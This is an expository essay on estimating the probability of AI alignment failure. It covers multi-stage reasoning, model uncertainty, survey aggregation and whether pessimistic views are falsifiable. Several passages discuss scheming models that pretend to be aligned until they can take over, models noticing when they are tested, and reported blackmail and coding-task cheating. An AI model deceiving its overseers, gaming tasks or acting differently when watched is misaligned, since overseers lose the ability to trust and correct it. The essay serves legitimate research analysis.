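The second row describes a forecaster who is unsure whether the world is generally dangerous or generally safe. Each step that comes true is evidence that the world is dangerous, so the next step becomes more likely. After five have come true, the sixth has a 91% chance, so multiplying by 80% again would be a mistake. Similarly, if alignment turned out to be hard in a way that surprised most people, that would be a reason to trust those who expected it, including on what happens next.

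The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named the multi-stage fallacy. His main example was the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance, for a total of about 2%. After Trump had passed four stages, the remaining two implied a 25% chance, while his chance on prediction markets was 74%. Yudkowsky added that a motivated sceptic can always list more stages.

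One election does not show that the method usually fails, and a 2% event sometimes happens. Yudkowsky also criticized Jeff Kaufman, who had used a long chain of steps to estimate the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional on the earlier steps, that he knew of no other route nearly as likely, and that he wanted to see more cases before anyone called the method a fallacy. He also addressed the criticism in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016).

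The same trick can also produce high estimates of catastrophe. Suppose two dozen things change between the last safe test and the first system able to take over, and the developers' methods must keep working through each change. If the methods have a 95% chance of surviving each one, and the changes are independent, the chance of surviving them all is 29%. A 90% chance overall would require 99.6% for each change, which sounds overconfident for any one of them. Any outcome will look unlikely if it is described as needing many things to happen.

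Sceptics also complain that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, because each extra step can contain a mistake that nobody has noticed. If each step of a ten-step argument has an independent 5% chance of containing one, the whole argument has about a 60% chance of being free of them. This complaint and Yudkowsky's charge can both be right, because multiplying probabilities can understate the chance of a scenario while readers overrate the argument for it. Finding a mistake returns the conclusion to whatever credence it had without the argument, rather than refuting it.

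### How earlier predictions turned out

The natural test of a theoretical argument is whether earlier predictions based on it were accurate. Theorists writing before 2020 rarely attached dates or probabilities to their warnings, so the warnings are hard to score.

Some of the warnings have come true in a mild form. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, the 2019 paper that Belrose and Pope credit with the modern idea of scheming, warned that a system could learn a goal that matches the intended one in training but departs from it elsewhere. The agent that ran past its coin did this a few years later. Theorists had also warned that systems would learn to satisfy the measure of success rather than the aim behind it. In one experiment that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human judges that the answers were right, without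 making them right more often. These successes should change anyone's view very little. Thorstad, who thinks the case for catastrophe is weak, also says there is no doubt that such errors will occur to some degree, so they are about as likely on his view as on the worried one.

Other theoretical expectations have proved inaccurate. Russell's cancer-curing machine was an illustration, not a forecast, but it reflected a common assumption that people would have to write goals into advanced AI as bare instructions, which it would follow literally. Language models understand the unstated part of a request well enough that literal obedience no longer looks like the main danger. Theory also misled researchers about neural networks in general. Before the rise of deep learning, they commonly assumed that a model with more adjustable parameters than training examples would memorise its examples and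 fail on new ones, but larger networks usually turned out to generalise better.

The most important prediction is that a system would behave well until it could take over, and then take over. No system has yet been able to take over, so the full prediction remains untested. Researchers could not begin to test its first half until models understood that they were in training.

Nobody appears to keep a systematic score of the predictions made by theoretical arguments about alignment. Forecasting sites can score an election forecast because everyone agrees on who won, but the people who judge these theoretical arguments already have a side. One reader may see an agent that runs past the coin it was trained to collect as an early case of the problem that will matter in superhuman systems. Thorstad notes that many such examples depend on very simple systems and that none comes close to the degree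 of failure a catastrophe would need. Both readings are possible because the theorists did not say in advance how severe the errors of weak systems should be if alignment is hard, or if it is easy.

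## Uncertainty about which considerations matter

Any argument about alignment may contain a mistake that nobody has noticed, and the most important argument may be one that nobody has thought of yet. Model uncertainty is doubt about whether the argument or model behind a probability is right. To allow for it, a forecaster must also estimate how likely the argument or model is to be right, which is usually harder than estimating the first probability.

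### The chance that an argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, asked what a reader should believe after seeing a safety report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure assumes that the report's own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the claim that the argument is sound, the reader needs a longer formula:

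P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given", so P(X | not A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is unsound. Suppose the reader gives the argument only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and thinks that even if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is only one in a thousand. The first half of the formula then contributes about one in a billion and the second half one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong. If the scientists refined their calculation and got one in a trillion, the total would barely change.

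More than one in a thousand scientific papers probably contain a serious error. Ord and colleagues cited an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers escape retraction. The mistake may lie in the theory, the model or the arithmetic. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody then knew that radioactive decay heats it. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the theory, but their model left out the lithium-7 reaction, and the bomb released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

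Ord and colleagues tested their method on the safety of particle colliders, which some people feared could destroy the Earth. One analysis had put the risk from an American collider at less than two in a billion per year, using an argument of about 30 steps. With a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each step, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%, which is far larger than the estimated risk. The argument did contain a flaw, because it relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions, and nobody would be here to notice if it hadn't. Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark pointed this out five years after the collider started running. Their corrected estimate was lower than the original, so finding a flaw doesn't always raise the estimated risk.

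### The "otherwise" term in alignment

Doubt about an argument pulls very low and very high estimates towards the middle. Ord and colleagues thought the correction hardly mattered for middling estimates, since it might turn 10% into 10.001%. But that holds only when the chance of a flaw is tiny. Arguments about alignment are much less secure than arguments in physics, so the correction can be large for almost any estimate.

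Suppose someone has an argument that the probability of catastrophe is 1%, is 80% confident in it, and would otherwise say 40%. The total is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 40%, or about 9%, of which the argument contributes less than one percentage point. Someone else has an argument for 95%, is 50% confident in it, and would otherwise say 5%. The total is 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 5%, or 50%. The table shows how the totals change if each person keeps the same argument and the same confidence in it but changes the "otherwise" figure.

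| Probability of catastrophe if the argument fails | Argument for 1%, trusted at 80% | Argument for 95%, trusted at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 48% |
| 5% | 2% | 50% |
| 40% | 9% | 68% |
| 90% | 19% | 93% |

Nobody has a model for estimating the probability of disaster if a reassuring argument is wrong. Ord and colleagues considered it the hardest part of the formula to estimate, even for colliders. For alignment, a forecaster could use past cases, but would then have to choose a reference class. The probability also depends on how the argument fails. Suppose the argument is that training on human writing gives AI systems human values. The danger could be great if the systems only learn to imitate those values, but there may be little danger if they acquire decent values in some other way.

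People who choose a moderate probability out of modesty about their knowledge can end up making a very strong claim. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal imagines asking a friend called Ed for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a huge eruption in the next 50 years. Ed knows nothing about volcanoes and thinks it would be overconfident to go below 5%, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, which is 700 times lower.

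The formula also creates a problem for confident sceptics. Thorstad's answers to Carlsmith's six steps implied a total of 0.00002%, or one in five million. If he had allowed a 1% chance that his reasoning was badly mistaken, and a 1% chance of catastrophe in that case, he would have reached one in 10,000, which is 500 times higher. In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a post on his blog Reflective Altruism, Thorstad objects to arguments that rely mainly on assigning a non-negligible probability to an implausible claim without substantial new evidence for it. The second 1% does need support, but keeping the original total also requires assuming either that the reasoning cannot be wrong or that a catastrophe would be just as unlikely if it were.

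Ord and colleagues considered a similar objection, that their method would forbid even dropping a pencil because nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world. They replied that there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it is just as likely to do so and the two risks cancel out. But people disagree about whether there is a plausible way for advanced AI to destroy the world.

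Extra arguments can reduce the dependence on the "otherwise" figure if they are independent. Physicists defending the Large Hadron Collider argued that any black holes it made would decay quickly. In case that was wrong, they also argued that dangerous black holes would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If someone has two independent reassuring arguments about alignment, each with a 20% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 4%, and the 9% total above falls to under 3%. If half of each argument's chance of failing instead comes from a premise they share, the chance that both fail is about 11% and the total is about 5%. Many reassuring arguments about alignment do share a premise, such as that good behaviour in weaker systems will carry over to stronger ones.

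### Uncertainty about each step

Alex Bates's essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* used uncertainty to argue that the danger is lower than most worried people think. Bates, who works in health economics, entered it in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-making foundation. Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities that discuss AI risk, 14 of whom called themselves at least marginal experts. They gave probabilities for a version of Carlsmith's six steps that assumes someone invents AGI and counts only catastrophes caused by out-of-control AI. Multiplying the average answers for each step gives 18.7%.

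Bates thought this figure hid how much the respondents disagreed about each step. To include that disagreement, Bates's program picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers and repeated the process 5,000 times. Bates treated each product as a world we might be living in. The risk was below 3% in just over half of these worlds and at least 50% in about 5% of them. Low results are common because one low answer makes the whole product low, however high the other answers are. Four answers of 60% followed by one of 10% give about 1.3%, even if the last answer is 100%.

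Bates's headline figure of 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds. This method converts probabilities to odds and averages them by multiplying, so 0.1% and 50% average to about 3% instead of 25%. Bates preferred the whole distribution to any single figure and argued that "means are misleading" when people's uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude.

Suppose a catastrophe requires two things to happen, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 1% or 100%. The probability of catastrophe is then equally likely to be 0.01%, 1%, 1% or 100%. The median is 1% and the mean is 25.5%. Three of the four cases are fairly safe, and none has a risk near 25.5%.

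Even so, someone who doesn't know which of the four worlds is real should give the catastrophe a probability of 25.5%. Among 400 planets, 100 of each kind, about 102 would suffer the catastrophe, and anyone who took bets on the planets at 1% would lose heavily. Someone unsure which probability is right should use the average, weighted by how likely each one is to be right. Commenters on Bates's essay made this objection and noted that 7.6% of the simulated worlds had a risk above 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 2.7 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe, which is already more than 1.6%.

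Another objection concerns the shuffling. Suppose one person gives every step 10% and another gives every step 99%, for totals of one in a million and 94%. The average of the two totals is 47%. If a program mixes their answers step by step, the average falls to under 3%, because most mixtures contain several of the low answers. But people who are pessimistic about one step are often pessimistic about the others for the same reasons. Bates's survey gives very different results depending on how one combines the answers:

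| How the 42 people's answers are combined | Result |
|---|---|
| Average each step, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Shuffle answers between people, geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |
| Shuffle answers between people, ordinary mean | 9.7% |
| Keep each person's answers together, geometric mean of odds | 2.3% |
| Keep each person's answers together, ordinary mean | 17.3% |

When Bates asked the same people directly for the overall probability, their average was 23.2%. Bates replied that the shuffling might roughly halve the result, a small error when answers differ by factors of ten or more. Bates also argued that the geometric mean is a sound way to pool forecasts from different people. That is a respectable position among forecasters, but it doesn't imply that one person who is unsure between several levels of risk should ignore the arithmetic mean.

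The distribution still matters for deciding what to do. Bates compared the situation to buying a house in a neighbourhood where one electrician did terrible work. The buyer might start by estimating a 10% chance of fire each year, then learn that the true figure is either 1% or 50%, depending on who wired the house. It then makes sense to find out who did the wiring before choosing between cheap insurance and moving out. Similarly, if alignment is either easy or nearly impossible, finding out which may be more useful than slightly improving current methods.

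Bates did much less to test whether the chain of steps is right, and listed this as a weakness. One basic check merged some of the six steps to leave four, which made very safe worlds somewhat less common but hardly changed the geometric mean. Commenters expected the same method to give much higher results with a model in which catastrophe could happen in many ways. Other models have no numbers to vary. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) splits the probability into four components, but its researchers found no expert estimates for them and declined to make a prediction.

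### Considerations that reverse a conclusion

The list of steps may also leave out something that would change the answer completely. In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Bostrom (2014) used the term "crucial consideration" for an idea that would overturn our conclusions about where to direct our efforts. He compared discovering one to a hiker who is carefully adjusting course and then notices that the compass needle has come loose, which makes all the earlier adjustments worthless.

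Such ideas often come in sequences that point alternately in opposite directions, which Bostrom called deliberation ladders. One of his examples is about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. It could bring cheap manufacturing and better medicine, so we should fund it. But terrorists could use it to make new weapons, so we should not. But someone will develop it eventually, and it would be better if responsible people did so first. But responsible people are already ahead, and more money would only leave less time to prepare. But people won't prepare seriously until a large project is under way, so perhaps the project should start now. Bostrom continued for several more steps and saw no reason to think the ladder ended where he stopped.

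He was discussing what to do, but the probability that alignment fails can swing in the same way. The answer to each of the following questions could raise or lower it.

| Question | Why it might be reassuring | Why it might be worrying |
|---|---|---|
| Can AI do alignment research? | It could find solutions much faster than people | A misaligned system could sabotage the work, and AI would also speed up the building of more capable systems |
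| Will several AI systems check one another? | Each could expose another's attempt to gain power | Systems with similar training may share a fault or cooperate |
| Will small failures come first? | Developers would get a warning and time to respond | Repairs could remove the visible symptoms and leave the cause |
| Will capabilities grow gradually? | Each new system would differ only slightly from one already tested | Careless developers would have time to catch up |

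Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone starts with a 50% probability that aligning advanced AI will be very hard. They then consider that AI can do alignment research, which divides the odds by four and lowers the probability to 20%. Next they consider that the AI might sabotage this research, which multiplies the odds by five and raises the probability to 56%. The possibility that AI systems would check one another divides the odds by three, giving 29%, and the possibility that those systems share a fault doubles the odds, giving 45%. Two people who agree about every consideration could therefore report 20% and 56% because one of them stopped thinking earlier.

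A forecaster can expect the next consideration to move the estimate a long way without knowing the direction, because anyone who expected it to raise the estimate should have raised it already. Bostrom suggested changing one's view less than a striking new argument seems to require, since other such arguments may follow. He thought such arguments overturned people's views less often in ordinary life because billions of people have tried to live well and seen the results. Nobody has yet had that kind of feedback on aligning an AI system that could take over the world.

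### The methods behind the numbers

A better method could make estimates less dependent on where each person stops adding considerations. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, reviewed 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard. They rated ten methods for rigour, handling of uncertainty, ease of use and usefulness to policymakers. Every method scored low or very low on at least one criterion. About 45% of the sources relied at least partly on subjective opinion, including every source on AI. Beard and colleagues rated individual opinion "very low" for handling uncertainty. They thought researchers often hid their doubts because admitting doubt would make their judgments look less credible.

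They also found that formal models do not guarantee agreement. Two groups used the same simple model to estimate the risk of a global pandemic from laboratory research on influenza, multiplying the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it would spread. Their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million. For AI, the review recommended structured methods such as the Delphi technique, in which experts give anonymous estimates, read one another's reasons and then revise their estimates. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends tracing the paths by which hazards could lead to harm and estimating how likely each one is. Carlsmith did much the same with six steps, which showed reviewers where they disagreed, but their probabilities for alignment difficulty still ranged from 0.1% to 80%.

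Several of titotal's eight reasons for the wide spread of estimates concern how people produce numbers. People can't be wrong by much about the population of Tanzania, because they know it is between ten thousand and a billion. A probability of extinction has no such limits and could be one in ten or one in a trillion. Data may not help much either. titotal extended the pattern in 13,000 terrorist attacks to an attack that killed everyone, and calculated a three in a billion chance of one in the next 50 years. A slight bend in the curve would have made that chance a thousand times smaller.

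The wording of a question can matter just as much. In a survey that titotal quotes, the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 5%. When the institute gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X", the median fell to 1 in 15 million. For extinction caused by AI, it fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million. The examples may have lowered the answers, but percentages may also have raised them, since people rarely use percentages for very unlikely events. At least one set of answers must be wrong by a factor of hundreds.

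Agreement between forecasters can also mislead. titotal warns that if a well-known thinker says 5% and others adjust their estimates towards it, the group may mistake its agreement for evidence. Something similar may happen with AI models. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports a survey of 241 models from 33 developers on the probability that advanced AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, a far narrower range than among human experts. Developers train these models on much of the same text, including people's published estimates, so 241 similar answers are much weaker evidence than 241 independent ones. When the models reasoned for longer, their estimates barely changed but their uncertainty grew, mostly towards higher risk.

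## What claims about alignment difficulty predict in advance

Forecasters would depend less on judgment if rival views about alignment made different predictions about the next few years. People can test a claim only when some observation is unlikely under that claim and likely under a rival. But some versions of both "alignment is hard" and "alignment is tractable" rule out almost nothing that people could observe before a dangerous AI system exists.

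The chance that a developer's next model behaves well in ordinary use depends on how hard alignment is and when the trouble shows. If alignment is easy, the chance might be 95%. If alignment is hard and the trouble shows early, it might be 50%. If alignment is hard but the trouble appears only in systems that could get away with it, the chance is 95% again, because weaker models will look just as they would if alignment were easy. Someone who gives each of these three hypotheses a third of their credence, and then sees five models in a row behave well, should cut the early-trouble hypothesis from 33% to 2% and raise the other two to 49% each, treating the five results as independent. Their total credence that alignment is hard falls from 67% to 51%, and a thousand more well-behaved models would not bring it below 50%.

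Good behaviour is equally likely under the two remaining hypotheses, so observing it doesn't favour either one. Anyone who worries about scheming has to take seriously the hypothesis that trouble comes late.

### The charge that the pessimistic case is unfalsifiable

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize, treat this as a serious fault. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, they criticize *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. The book argues that AI systems trained by anything like present methods will acquire preferences very different from ours. Once these systems are more powerful than people, it argues, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

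Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory of how training shapes goals that also makes predictions about present systems, and they find none in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They don't ask for a murderous superintelligence as proof. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares, who were writing about alignment long before language models existed, did not foresee that systems so good with language would be easy to make friendly. Afterwards the two maintained that their theory had been compatible with this all along. Barnett and colleagues call this method closer to theology than to science.

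The book's online appendix cites evidence from real models, including blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and an episode in which the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares think these cases look just like "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues answer that people also blackmail, cheat and admire Hitler, so the cases fit human drives better. Neither side had said beforehand what an alien drive would look like, so each could cite the same incidents as support.

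The two sides also disagree about whether friendly behaviour is evidence of friendly goals. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a model trained to sound friendly will sound friendly whatever its goals are. Barnett and colleagues reply that, by the same reasoning, a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be plotting to poison everyone, and nobody believes that without specific evidence. But a generous coworker and a careful poisoner would both bring cookies. We trust the coworker because people have known millions of coworkers and hardly any were poisoners. We have no such record for AI systems more capable than people.

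S.K. replied point by point in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a commentary on a discussion forum. S.K. argues that no existing model could survive without people or take over the world, so a model with bad goals would gain nothing by trying, and that the newest models probably notice when they are being tested. This explains why nobody has caught a chatbot plotting a takeover, but it fits poorly with the appendix, because a system patient enough to wait until it could win would not have blackmailed anyone in a test. Pessimists can plausibly say that clumsy schemers will come before skilled ones, but that predicts early trouble, and a long run of clean results would count against it.

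Yudkowsky argues that an end point can be easier to predict than the path to it. Defenders point out that nobody can predict the moves of the chess program Stockfish, but everyone knows it will beat a human. Similarly, nobody can say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but it will almost certainly decay within an hour. Critics reply that people who can predict an end point can usually predict part of the path too. For example, an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say beforehand where it will appear in the sky. The chess and decay predictions also rest on long records, since Stockfish has won a great many games and physicists have measured half-lives in huge numbers of atoms.

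Other defenders argue that a theory is falsifiable only relative to another theory. Yudkowsky's view made distinctive predictions against people who thought general AI was impossible in their lifetimes, or that it would remain a passive tool. It makes few against someone who also expects powerful, goal-directed AI but thinks it will turn out friendly. The friendly view likewise makes few distinctive predictions against his, and nobody takes this as proof that it is false. This defence works for the late-trouble hypothesis but not for a vague theory that allows anything. Each time a weak model behaves well, the evidence favours someone who was 95% sure it would over someone who gave it even odds.

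The charge that no one can test the hypothesis that trouble will appear only late does not refute the pessimists, but it makes their confidence hard to justify. A person who gives the hypothesis a 20% probability and has no way to test it can reasonably stay at 20%, but someone above 90% needs theoretical arguments strong enough to justify that number with almost no other evidence.

### What optimists would have to see

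Barnett and colleagues expect AI systems to pass through a long middle stage in which they can resist control in some circumstances but not others. Their example is Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which could not take over the world. They expect developers to notice and correct problems during that stage, as happened between GPT-1 and GPT-5. They don't say what would make them abandon this view. If fixed faults count as evidence that iteration works, and an absence of faults counts as evidence that models are safe, almost nothing counts against it. The clearest contrary evidence would be a serious failure without milder ones before it, or a fault that developers thought they had fixed but that was only hidden.

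In 2025, Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, grew nervous that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its results, was making models deceptive, and he wrote an internal memo about it. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he concedes that the memo "didn't age well", because measured misalignment fell in later models. His worry was testable, and he became more hopeful when it turned out to be wrong. He was disappointed, however, by his team's work on supervising AI on difficult tasks with no clear right answer, which took up much of its 2025 research and made little progress.

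In January 2026 Leike thought developers were still doing alignment "on easy mode", since people could read and understand what models produced. He thinks researchers need only build an AI as good as they are at alignment research and trust it to do the rest, rather than align a superintelligence directly. He expects them to be able to check its work because alignment is their own field. A commenter objected that copies of one model would share the same subtle errors of judgment, leaving nobody independent to catch them. People could test this before any dangerous system exists by having separate human teams redo a sample of the automated research and checking whether the copies make the same mistakes.

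Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, also from 2026, reports two larger changes of mind. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He argues that developers can fail many times and still learn, because progress is smooth and no single new model will gain a decisive advantage. An abrupt jump in capability would therefore count against his argument. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his probability of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Using the midpoints, a change that large requires evidence about 12 times as likely if humanity survives as if it doesn't. Dalrymple had found models more aligned than he expected, but someone who takes the late-trouble hypothesis seriously would give that observation a likelihood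 ratio much closer to 1.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, has written that the risk depends heavily on how hard people try, Transformer reports. So if the world makes an enormous effort and nothing goes wrong, the optimists may still have been wrong to think alignment was easy.

### Predictions on record

In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic describes three scenarios for the difficulty of alignment. In the optimistic one, existing techniques are already largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is plausible but a substantial effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, the problem is essentially unsolvable. Anthropic gives no probabilities for these scenarios, but it names the failure of safety techniques as a sign of the pessimistic one. It also warns that the worst cases might look like the optimistic scenario until very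 powerful systems exist. It concludes that developers should assume they may be in a bad scenario until they have sufficient evidence otherwise, but does not say how much evidence would be sufficient.

Hubinger, who also works at Anthropic, did give numbers. In early 2024 he listed three ways in which a system might learn the wrong goals, and in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) he went back over them:

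- Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, might produce a misaligned agent by itself. He had given this a 5–10% chance of being catastrophic and lowered it to 1–5%, because larger models went on behaving like predictors.
- Later training might bring out a misaligned character among the many that a model can imitate. He had given this 10–15%. It has happened, but only in what he calls the easy version, where the bad character is simple to spot.
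- Training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company, might produce an agent with long-term goals of its own. He had given this 20–25%.

The third worry is a chain of steps. Long tasks reward a system for gathering resources and influence, and doing them well requires it to pursue goals consistently over time. Most agents with long-term goals would pretend to be aligned so that training left those goals alone. Once a system is pretending, its performance no longer depends on its real goals, so training doesn't constrain them and they can drift anywhere. Hubinger thought in late 2025 that developers had barely begun the first two steps, so the evidence until then had little bearing on the danger he rated highest. For the first worry, on which evidence did arrive, a likelihood ratio of less than 3 is enough to move from the middle of his old range to the middle of his new one.

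Two other claims are about how alignment changes with capability. In 2022, Soares described a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly become general and its existing alignment breaks. The Windows on Theory blog post *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, but not fast enough to match the higher stakes.

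Yudkowsky once made a formal bet with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, recorded in Christiano's post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). Christiano gave AI less than an 8% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by 2025. Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. He won in July 2025, when experimental models from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the result revealed little, because those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve.

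Under the terms of the bet, Yudkowsky's win counts as a likelihood ratio of 2 in his favour. The bet concerns alignment only indirectly: Christiano had written that a gold medal might raise his probability of a sudden takeoff in AI capabilities from 30% to 50%, and a sudden takeoff would leave less time to learn from weaker systems. The two also looked for something that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that he could make a surprising prediction of his own, but they found no clean disagreement that would resolve "before the end of days". Christiano was willing to bet on very fast economic growth before any catastrophe, but Yudkowsky could have collected only once the end of the world looked close.

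Few of these people wrote down what would change their minds, so most entries in the last column are inferences from their claims.

| Claim | Who and when | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI has more than a 16% chance of olympiad gold by 2025 | Yudkowsky, 2022 | No gold by the deadline, though only weakly |
| AI has less than an 8% chance of olympiad gold by 2025 | Christiano, 2022 | A gold medal, which came in 2025 |
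| Existing alignment breaks when abilities become general | Soares, 2022 | Alignment that survives a large, sudden gain in ability |
| Existing techniques are largely sufficient (optimistic scenario) | Anthropic, 2023 | The same techniques failing on stronger models |
| The problem is essentially unsolvable (pessimistic scenario) | Anthropic, 2023 | Techniques that demonstrably work on systems more capable than people |
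| Training on long real-world tasks has a 20–25% chance of being catastrophic | Hubinger, 2024 | Systems trained this way whose internal workings show no pretence |
| A mature AI's preferences will almost certainly not match ours, however people train it | Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Developers reliably predicting a model's goals from its training |
| Developers can keep correcting AI as it gradually gains power | Barnett and colleagues, 2025 | A serious failure with no milder forerunner |
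| Developers can manage misalignment as reinforcement learning grows | Leike, 2026 | Worse misalignment in later, more heavily trained models |
| More capable models are also more aligned | Windows on Theory, 2026 | Stronger models following their developers' rules less well |

Only the olympiad claims came with a probability, a deadline and an agreed way to judge them, and they aren't about alignment. Among the others, the optimists' claims are easier to test soon because they concern the next few models. Bad results from those models could therefore weaken the optimists' case, but good results will do little to refute the strongest pessimists.

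### Predictable updating

A person's probabilities can contradict one another even if no prediction ever resolves. As Carlsmith explained in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), a coherent credence equals the average of the credences a person might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is.

Someone with a 10% credence that AI will cause a catastrophe might also think there is a 50% chance that a certain warning sign will appear, such as a model hiding its goals from its developers, and expect to go to 40% if it does. These numbers are inconsistent. Even if the sign's absence would take them to 0%, their credence should already be 0.5 × 40% = 20%. If they are sure about the 10%, they could lower the sign's probability to 25% or less, or lower the 40% to 20% or less.

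The same arithmetic limits how much anyone can expect to change their mind. If a credence had more than a 1/*x* chance of growing *x* times larger, the average of its possible future values would exceed its present value. So nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their credence will ever double. Thorstad's answers implied a risk of 0.00002%, so the chance of ever seeing evidence that justified more than 0.2% had to be below 1 in 10,000. Likewise, someone 99.99% sure of doom must think it at most 1% likely that they will ever drop to 99%, since that would multiply their credence in avoiding doom by 100.

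Carlsmith thought he had broken the rule himself. His original 5% estimate for a catastrophe by 2070 included a 65% chance that the relevant systems would exist by then, so it implied a risk of about 8% if they did. He realised he would be far more frightened than that if he met machines that were better than people at science and strategy. Soon afterwards he more than doubled his estimate, which by his earlier numbers should have been less than 50% likely. He suspects this happens because a distant danger feels abstract, even to someone who accepts the argument for it. He decided the 5% had been wrong, and he advises against keeping an old estimate for the sake of consistency.

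Someone can expect to become more worried without breaking the rule that their current probability should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace about a boat on a river. There is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that it is deadly if it exists, so the passenger's risk of dying is 8%. A mile on, a sign will appear if there is no waterfall. The passenger should expect an 80% chance that the sign will be missing and the risk will rise to 10%, and a 20% chance that the sign will appear and the risk will fall to zero. A missing sign would not justify raising the risk to 50%. Similarly, someone who expects AGI to arrive, and thinks it is probably safe, may expect to grow a little more worried as it approaches.

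Both sides break the rule when they count only the evidence that favors their view. Carlsmith recalls overhearing a worried person say in 2018 that they would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical arguments for comfort. If a pessimist at 80% sees a 60% chance that somebody will catch a model scheming within a year, and would rise to 85% if that happened, they must fall to 72.5% if it doesn't. An optimist at 5% who sees a 95% chance of a year without such a case, and would drop to 4% after one, must rise to 24% if a model is caught.

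### What a discriminating test would look like

In a good test, the two sides would assign very different probabilities to a result and write them down before anyone ran the test. A reader of Carlsmith's essay tried something like this alone in *Some of my predictable updates on AI*. The reader listed forecasts for the next year or so and how to update if they failed, but called them speculative and imprecise.

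Hubinger has proposed experiments that could provide such a result. Researchers would build "model organisms", which are models they deliberately misalign in a known way to study misalignment. He wants to use them next on his third worry. In one version, researchers could train a contained model to run simulated businesses over long periods, where gathering resources and influence helped it succeed. They would then check whether it had acquired goals of its own and was behaving well only to protect them. Pessimists like Hubinger should expect to find this fairly often. Many optimists expect such a model to stay open to correction, because it learned to reason from human writing.

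Watching a model's behaviour would not be enough to tell whether it is only pretending to be aligned. Hubinger prefers interpretability, which means examining a model's internal workings. He argues that a more capable model can get better at pretending, but it isn't clear that it gets better at not thinking about the pretence. Researchers could first test their methods by planting hidden goals in some models and counting how many a separate team finds.

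The quality of the method matters a great deal. Suppose a model would develop a hidden goal 70% of the time if alignment is hard and 10% of the time if it is easy, and that the method never raises a false alarm. For someone who starts at 50%, the results would be:

| Share of hidden goals the method finds | Credence that alignment is hard if it finds one | Credence if it finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
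| All | 87.5% | 25% |
| Half | 87.5% | 41% |

If a method misses many problems, finding one is as strong evidence as it would be with a better method, but finding none is much weaker evidence. This is one reason for pessimists to discount clean results until researchers know how much their methods miss.

Even a perfect method would not test the view that trouble starts only when a system could actually take over, because the model in the experiment could not take over. Researchers might try to convince the model that it could, without letting it suspect a test. But S.K. thinks the best models already notice tests, and Leike reports early signs of this, although he thinks it explains only a small part of the improvement he measured. Anyone who holds the late-trouble hypothesis in this strict form should say so before the experiment, because if no result could lower their credence, no result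 should raise it.

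## What tests and incidents with current models have shown

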